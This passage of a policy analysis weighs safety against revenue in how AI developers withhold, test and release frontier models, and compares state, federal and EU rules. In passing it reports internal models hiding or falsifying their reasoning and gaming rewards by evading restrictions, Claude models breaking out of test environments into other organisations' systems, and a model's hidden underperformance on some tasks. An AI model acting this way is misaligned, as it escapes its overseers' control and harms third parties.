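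The revenue check doesn't help much with GPT-2, because OpenAI had no sales to lose or protect in February 2019, though it did get a lot of publicity. OpenAI gave researchers access and eventually released the weights, which fits a safety motive better than a plan to sell the model. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, but the concern was reasonable when OpenAI did not yet know what the model could do, and being wrong about the danger isn't evidence of a commercial motive.

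By the time of GPT-3, OpenAI had a commercial reason for withholding the model and said so. In June 2020 it said that selling access through an API would help fund its research, that few companies could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that an API would let it respond to misuse. In September it gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Other customers could still use the API.

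Fear of misuse can explain why OpenAI would trust only a few companies with GPT-3's weights, but not why it granted an exclusive licence, which stopped it from licensing the model to another company that would have guarded it just as carefully. In 2022 Meta began sharing the weights of a similarly large model with researchers, and OpenAI still kept GPT-3's private. Money therefore explains the licence better than safety does, although the API did give OpenAI real control over misuse.

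OpenAI kept more of GPT-4's technical details secret. The "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, training method and compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The safety reason could have been that the details would help a careless developer build a similar model. It could not have been to keep the public from using GPT-4, because OpenAI was already selling access to anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. The details would also have helped a careful competitor, so secrecy served both purposes, and the checks cannot show which one motivated it.

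More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4's behaviour before its release, but those tests did not let them judge whether publishing the details OpenAI withheld would have been dangerous. The best evidence of OpenAI's reasons comes from Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, who admitted to The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

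### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private, as it does with all its models, and also refused to sell general access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times Fable 5.2's current price.

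Anthropic gave up some revenue by withholding Mythos Preview, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the decision hurt it commercially. But the company was short of compute, so it lost only the extra that the model would have earned over other uses of the same machines. The free use it provided was worth little more than one day of its average revenue for the first half of 2026, and cost less than that to provide. In return, Anthropic gained a close relationship with some very large customers and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard such announcements as marketing, but accepts that the cautious release may have been justified.

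Anthropic let several outside groups, including government organisations, test the model for dangerous abilities, which counts in its favour. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a large improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Reports from Anthropic's partners are less independent, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom have all invested in the company.

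Anthropic does worse on the written standard. In February it had adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold the model did not come from that policy. It judged catastrophic risks to be low and limited access because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic was therefore stricter than its rules required, but outsiders could not tell in advance what would lead it to relax the restrictions.

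On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it put Fable 5 on general sale. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the price was double that of Anthropic's Opus models. The two announcements do not quite contradict each other, because Fable 5 passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic admitted that this would also divert some legitimate security work. Its 2 June statement had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it apparently decided to launch with imprecise ones. However, Anthropic had not published any test that Fable 5 had to pass, so outsiders could not see what had changed since 2 June.

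Within days, the US government learned of a way around the safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. In response, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The dispute leaves it unclear whether the safeguards were good enough.

No rival had matched the model's hacking skills by the June release, so that could not have forced it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version that partners received. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Selling Fable 5 before then fits both a wish to make the most of the sales window and a belief that the safeguards worked.

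The government also influenced who got access. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations and the White House opposed it. The small number of users in May therefore doesn't reflect Anthropic's caution alone. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June after working with the government.

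Safety concerns probably explain most of the April decision. Anthropic could name a specific danger, outsiders confirmed much of it, and the company turned away paying customers. Commercial pressure more plausibly influenced the timing in June, when the company had a very profitable model to sell and no public standard to hold it back.

### Keeping a model for the company's own use

In November 2026 some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than the ones on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders thought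 the control problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly because customers might misuse it, whereas many employees in November feared what a model might do on its own. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by evading safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

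Companies have a strong financial incentive to release a model rather than keep it for internal use, because they can't recover its cost through sales otherwise. Anthropic's sales also depend heavily on its newest models. If it stopped releasing new ones while rivals continued, many customers would eventually leave.

The company would also lose information about how people use its best models. Thompson thinks that real-world use is the most powerful source of data for improving models, and that this is a major reason both companies sell subscriptions so cheaply. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of tokens from Claude or $14,000 worth from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Anthropic began keeping data from all Fable customers for 30 days, it said it would not train on that data, but Thompson doubts that this will last.

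Still, an unsold model can earn money indirectly by helping to build the next one. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic's risk report on the model describes heavy use for coding and generating data.

The value of this is uncertain. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not compress two years of AI progress into one, and attributed the model's unusually large gains to other causes, though it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. A future model that could speed up progress that much might be most valuable to its developer if competitors had no access to it.

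When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the model would, without alerting users, perform worse on tasks involved in building frontier language models. The company said it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models. Stratechery reports that Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to an older model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it stood to lose almost no revenue while protecting its research lead. The safety reason may be sincere, but Anthropic would have had a good commercial reason to impose the restriction anyway.

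Keeping a model in-house reduces the risk that a customer will misuse it. It does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself will misbehave, because employees give it access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic's risk report considers how such a model could tamper with the company's systems or influence its decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Undetected faults could then affect later models. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had not done for any earlier model. It judged the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

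Unreleased models can also harm people outside the company that developed them. Mills reports that such models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic says an internal model is not automatically safe, because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. Internal-only use can also remove a useful check, since outside testers may never see a model that its developer does not plan to release.

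Mills reports that the employees who fear executives will choose profits over safety have direct knowledge of the risks. Several thought executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back at a commercial cost and gave one example, a delay to the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Leaders at both companies have also spoken publicly about the risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted a proposal for industry-wide limits.

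These answers are hard to test. The employees are anonymous, and they fear decisions that executives may not have made yet. The training delay is the most concrete example, because it probably cost Anthropic money, but the company did not tell Mills how long it lasted. A requirement that "could" slow releases is weaker evidence than one that has. Both companies would be easier to believe if they published the conditions under which they would refuse to use a model internally, and let outsiders check whether they had kept to them.

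Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them for business, science or mathematics. This would recover some of the revenue and make misuse harder, though staff would still be working with models they might not be able to control. Thompson predicted in June that Anthropic would cite safety as it restricted its API and moved towards specialised products, because owning the product people use every day is also the best way to keep them as customers. A company that did this could reserve its best model for its own research and still charge for much of what the model can do, so it would sacrifice little by refusing to sell direct access.

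## Choosing rules for developing and releasing closed models

A regulator has to decide what companies are getting wrong before choosing a rule for closed models. Companies could be at fault in at least four ways, and a rule that corrects one fault can make another worse.

A company may release a model too early because waiting shortens the time it has to sell the model. A check before release addresses that. A company may also choose a release date that suits it and its customers while outsiders bear the harm. The payback formula leaves out this harm, but liability law can add it. The danger may instead arise before release, when staff use a model that the company cannot fully control. Rules triggered by a sale come too late for that, so the duties have to start during development. Finally, a company may give so few people access that nobody independent can examine the model, and businesses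 without access fall behind those that have it. Researchers then need a right to test the model, and other customers need to know how to qualify for access.

These remedies can conflict. A test that delays a sale by a month also gives staff, and perhaps a few partners, another month of exclusive access to the model. If internal use is the main danger, the delay increases the risk.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

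California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to document and publish how they manage risk. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

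A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it responds and how it protects unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report on it that summarizes the developer's risk assessments. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

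The law does not make developers wait for permission, so it leaves W, the sales window, unchanged, but it adds to F, the fixed cost of research and training. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

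Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale without a published test. It requires thresholds only for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had judged to be low for Mythos Preview.

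An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that weakened the bill. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and decided that some incidents count only if they cause actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. If such a break-in hurt nobody and did limited damage, SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

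SB 53 does apply to internal-only use. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house and the risk that the model will get around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. However, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have this duty, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and kept its models for its own research might never have to send a summary.

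The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who report the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments in March 2026 adopted California's revenue test and cut the penalties by 90%. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports similar penalties in a law Illinois enacted in July. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and much larger fines.

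| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Largest penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Partly from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
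| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how the state can enforce and update it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator can write further rules as technology changes, without waiting for the legislature. Developers will also have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. It therefore covers a model that a company builds or runs in the state, even if the company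 only uses it in-house.

In Europe, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Act's disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's go on the developer's website, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, large enough to weigh against the gain from an early release. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which would reduce Q, the amount sold. But the duties apply to models placed on that market, so a model that a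 company uses only for its own research largely falls outside them.

A weakness of disclosure rules is that companies report on themselves. Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit checks whether a developer meets its obligations, so it can catch a company that ignores its framework but does little about a framework that is too lenient.

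On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes outside audits. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it covers internal use. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

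*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is good where nobody yet knows which safeguards work, but weaker where a specific danger is already known, because a company can meet every disclosure duty and still release a model that poses that danger.

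Congress could override these state laws, but no federal statute had done so by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. This use is mostly internal, so a duty tied to release would miss it.

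### Pre-release testing

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary test for models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests, rather than a compute or revenue threshold, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and works with the government to choose those partners.

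EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes the 30 days as a period before public release. The order places the 30 days before release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

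Testing changes W if it delays a sale. Otherwise it mostly adds staff time to F. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and it rules out any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers stay out, if the government defines "covered" too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. The order is also poorly suited to models used only internally. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but if it never plans to release the model, there is no release date from which to count back 30 days.

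The government had already been testing unreleased models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access, although no law makes the centre permanent. CAISI says that it has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model can do if someone gets past its filters, which a test of the finished product might miss.

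People disagree about how voluntary the June order is in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a progressive think tank critical of the administration, cites the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it launched with a small group of partners instead. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, had already concluded on 26 June that a nominally voluntary programme had become involuntary licensing. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but two weeks before the planned launch it had seen the government use export controls against Anthropic, a company in conflict with the government.

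### Licensing

Under a licensing rule, a developer must pass a test before it can sell a model. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. No US statute requires a licence for a frontier model. A federal scheme would need clear authority from Congress, and developers could argue in court that restrictions on what models produce violate freedom of speech.

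Supporters of licensing can point out that a licence is the only instrument here that stops a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, however much the company stands to earn. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order rejects licences but creates the main thing a mandatory scheme would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

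If a regulator refuses to license a model for release, the developer has already spent F and can sell nothing. Investors would allow for that risk in advance. If one model in ten were refused, each approved model would have to earn about 11% more to cover the same research costs. Requiring a licence to begin training would move the decision to before most of the money is spent, and would also cover models used only internally. But the regulator could not test a model before it was trained, so it would have to judge the developer's plans and security instead.

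A government with power over releases could also abuse it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party early access to a new model, or delaying one company's product to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to make any such power subject to public disclosure and court review.

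### Liability and insurance

Instead of deciding when a model is safe enough, a government can make the developer pay for harm and leave the decision to the company. Let h be the expected harm to outsiders from each million tokens sold, and λ (lambda) the share of that harm the developer expects to pay for. The payback formula becomes:

surplus = W × Q × (p − s − f − λh) + L − F − U

Today λ is below 1, because some victims never learn what harmed them, some cannot prove it and some harms exceed what the company could pay. The effect on a release date can be large. Suppose another week of testing would cost the developer $200 million in lost earnings and reduce expected harm to outsiders by $500 million. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm saves only $50 million by waiting, so it releases. It would wait only if λ were above 40%. (These figures are invented, and they ignore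 what customers lose while they wait.)

A company may also be liable for a model it only uses internally, for example if the model breaks into somebody's computers. The cost of that liability does not depend on sales, so it belongs in F.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, state lawmakers shifted their focus from liability to transparency. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims can still bring ordinary claims, but it gives them no new right to sue. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so victims may struggle to obtain the best evidence of what went wrong. The developer's published framework could still help show what care it had promised.

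A House Democrat has since drafted a proposal to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Four nonprofits have already sued to freeze frontier development at five companies, as Matthew Nagle (2026) describes in *Just the Docs*. If a court granted the freeze, it would act as a ban instead of making developers pay for harm.

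Compulsory insurance could deal with companies too small to pay for the damage they might do. The developer would pay a premium in place of the uncertain λh, and an insurer that expected to lose money on careless clients would have reason to inspect them. However, insurers set premiums from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes, so a cautious insurer would charge a lot or cap its cover well below the worst case. High premiums would also burden small developers most, and most of the other rules try to spare them.

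### Protected access for researchers

A closed developer can refuse a researcher an account, or cancel it when the findings are embarrassing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, proposed legal protection for good-faith outside testing, like the protection some security researchers have. SB 53 adopted much of the report's approach to transparency but did not create a right of access. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but does not require them to involve any.

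SB 53's definition of deployment would still help, because it excludes giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it. A developer can therefore give testers early access without having to publish its release report yet.

A right of access could cover the same large developers as SB 53, apply from the day of release and carry a fine for cutting off a qualified researcher without good cause. The developer would have to provide some capacity and staff time, which would add a little to F but would not affect the sales window. The main commercial danger is that somebody would use a research account to distil the model. A limit on volume would reduce that danger. For example, a quota of 10,000 answers per project would be 0.3% of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting.

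Research accounts would not provide access to internal-only models, which outsiders could examine only on the company's premises or through a government tester. They also would not help a business that wants to buy a model reserved for its competitors. To help such a business, the developer or the government would have to publish the conditions for becoming a trusted partner and apply them to every applicant.

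### What keeps a delay short

A fixed deadline is the simplest protection for the sales window. The June order lets the government have access up to thirty days before partners do, but it sets no date for a decision and no limit on the partner stage that follows. Even a short delay is harder to plan around when nobody knows its length, and OpenAI could not tell its customers when GPT-5.6's limited preview would end.

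A firmer rule would allow release on day 31 unless the agency had objected in writing, and would allow a quick appeal of any objection in court. An understaffed agency might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so such a deadline would need to come with funding for testers.

Developers also need to know what they are being tested for. New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the federal framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,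 reported that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Publishing every test question would let developers train their models to pass, and might give attackers useful information. The government could keep the questions secret but publish the level of ability that triggers a review and what a developer must do to pass.

Confidential handling protects developers' profit margins, because leaked details would help rivals catch up. Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets but must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The June order provides for nondisclosure and protection of intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing so much sensitive material in federal systems makes them a target for hackers. If hackers stole a model with its safeguards removed, the harm could go well beyond lost sales.

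Thresholds that exempt small firms matter because compliance is largely a fixed cost. A hypothetical compliance bill of $10 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a company with $100 million in annual sales, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. SB 53's revenue test prevents most of this disproportionate burden on small firms.

California's compute threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. Moonshot says that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If so, an equally capable model that would have taken 10^26 operations with the older methods would need only 4 × 10^25, well under the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment records that critics raised this problem with SB 1047, and warned that a fixed number could also catch routine models as computing gets cheaper. From January 2027 a California agency must recommend updates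 to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The federal order avoids the problem by testing what a model can do, but a developer then may not know whether the rule applies until it has spent most of the money. A sensible compromise is to require an early test of models above a compute threshold, and to base any further duties on the result.

Large developers can also gain from rules they help write. The June order tells agencies to design the framework with AI developers. On the day the president signed it, Kristian Stout warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review based on classified tests could favour incumbents and slow innovation. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points to one way this could happen. If the government briefs some companies and publishes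 nothing, the others must decide whether to join a programme they have not seen. Consulting the industry is reasonable because it knows the technology best, but publishing the resulting criteria would let smaller competitors and outside experts object to terms that suit only the companies consulted.

### A 30-day test before and after the model is ready

How much a test costs depends mainly on when it starts. If a test lasts T days and begins H days before the model is otherwise ready to sell, the delay in days is:

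D = max(0, T − H)

Suppose a developer will be ready to release a model on 1 April. It has a nearly final version by the start of March, and its staff spend March running their own safety checks, working on the product and preparing machines. Government testers can test the model during March or afterwards.

Extending the earlier estimate for a four-week delay at Anthropic to 30 days gives a loss of up to about $4.4 billion in immediate sales, or about $0.9 billion if the older model keeps the same machines fully in use. The table uses the lower figure, which depends on the same invented 25% advantage for the new model.

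| | Test begins 2 March | Test begins 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Model on sale if it passes | 1 April | 1 May |
| Delay | None | 30 days |
| Illustrative lost revenue | None | $0.9 billion |
| Model on sale if testers find a serious fault on day 20 | 10 April | 10 May |
| Delay with the fault | 9 days | 39 days |
| Illustrative lost revenue with the fault | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

The lower rows assume two weeks of repairs and a five-day retest limited to what has changed. In both cases the fault itself adds nine days, which is the delay the rule is meant to cause. The other 30 days in the right-hand column provide no extra safety, and they would use up more than a fifth of a 4.4-month sales window if rivals did not have to wait too.

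A partner stage adds more time. If it lasted 12 days, as GPT-5.6's did, a model that passed would go on general sale on 13 April or 13 May, though the partners might already be paying by then. At its October pace, OpenAI's total sales over 12 days come to about $1.6 billion. OpenAI lost much less than that in June and July because it kept selling its older models.

Early testing works only if the version testers see is close to the one customers get. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an early version of Mythos Preview performed much worse than the one partners received, so late changes can make a large difference. The developer would have to declare late changes, and testers would need time to repeat any tests those changes might affect.

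There would have been enough time for a 30-day test of at least one important model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so a test that began the day they started would have finished with more than a week to spare. The testers would have been looking for dangerous behaviour while employees were first giving the model access to the company's code and computers.

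## Choosing rules for models with published weights

Most rules for closed models work because the developer keeps running the model and can change the terms of access. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). That same month, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded, as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out.

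After publication, a developer cannot see what people ask the model, ban a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. It also cannot report most incidents, because it will not hear of them. Liability also weakens, because a victim would have to work out which model an attacker ran on private machines, and the attacker may have altered and renamed it. That pushes λ, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for, towards zero. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing a published model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of compute.

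### What a government can still control

Publication is the easiest point to regulate because a known company does it once, on a date it chooses. A government with power over that company can require it to test the model or delay the release. The US has little power over Chinese developers. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

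A government can also regulate companies that host published models on its territory. In 2025 the Trump administration considered requiring US companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked the idea.

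A host can watch for misuse much as a closed developer does, and Stout thinks that companies providing access are often in the best position to deal with it. But a host did not train the model and cannot promise that the model has no hidden faults, so strict liability might make US hosts drop Chinese models. Attackers would also avoid any host that checked them, which is easier with a smaller model. K3 is so large that nearly everyone has to rent servers to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on one well-equipped server. A rule on hosts would therefore be least effective against GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking than K3 and worries security officials most.

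Large-scale use is a third target for regulation. The House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. They concluded that such models are already common in American business and hard to trace, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. They compared this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. If banks, hospitals and utilities had to record which models they run, they could replace a faulty one much more quickly. The rule would not help against criminals, because they would not keep the records.

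### How much risk publication adds

Publishing a model's weights adds risk only if it gives attackers something they could not already get. It adds little risk if an equally capable model is already free to download, but more if the only comparable models are closed, because attackers no longer face filters, account checks and monitoring. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

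In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. It also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

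| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 and $85 per run |

Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated network had no defenders or alarms. The open-weight models' safeguards did little to stop the testers, who got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

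Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models on sale completed it in six or seven, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). GLM-5.3 came closer, trailing leading US systems by about four months, according to a NIST estimate reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had refused to put on general sale in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

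Four months is a short time to repair software, given how slowly Anthropic's partners were fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found. AISI warns against applying its estimate to dangers in other fields, such as biology, where the lag could differ.

Evidence from real attacks is thinner. The House committees, citing public reports, describe an attacker who used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attacker may not have needed published weights.

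### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

After K3's launch, White House officials debated sanctioning Chinese developers and banning US cloud companies from doing business with them. *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, says OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security.

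Other technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, force suppliers to compete, and keep customers from depending on one provider. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask for more compute for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

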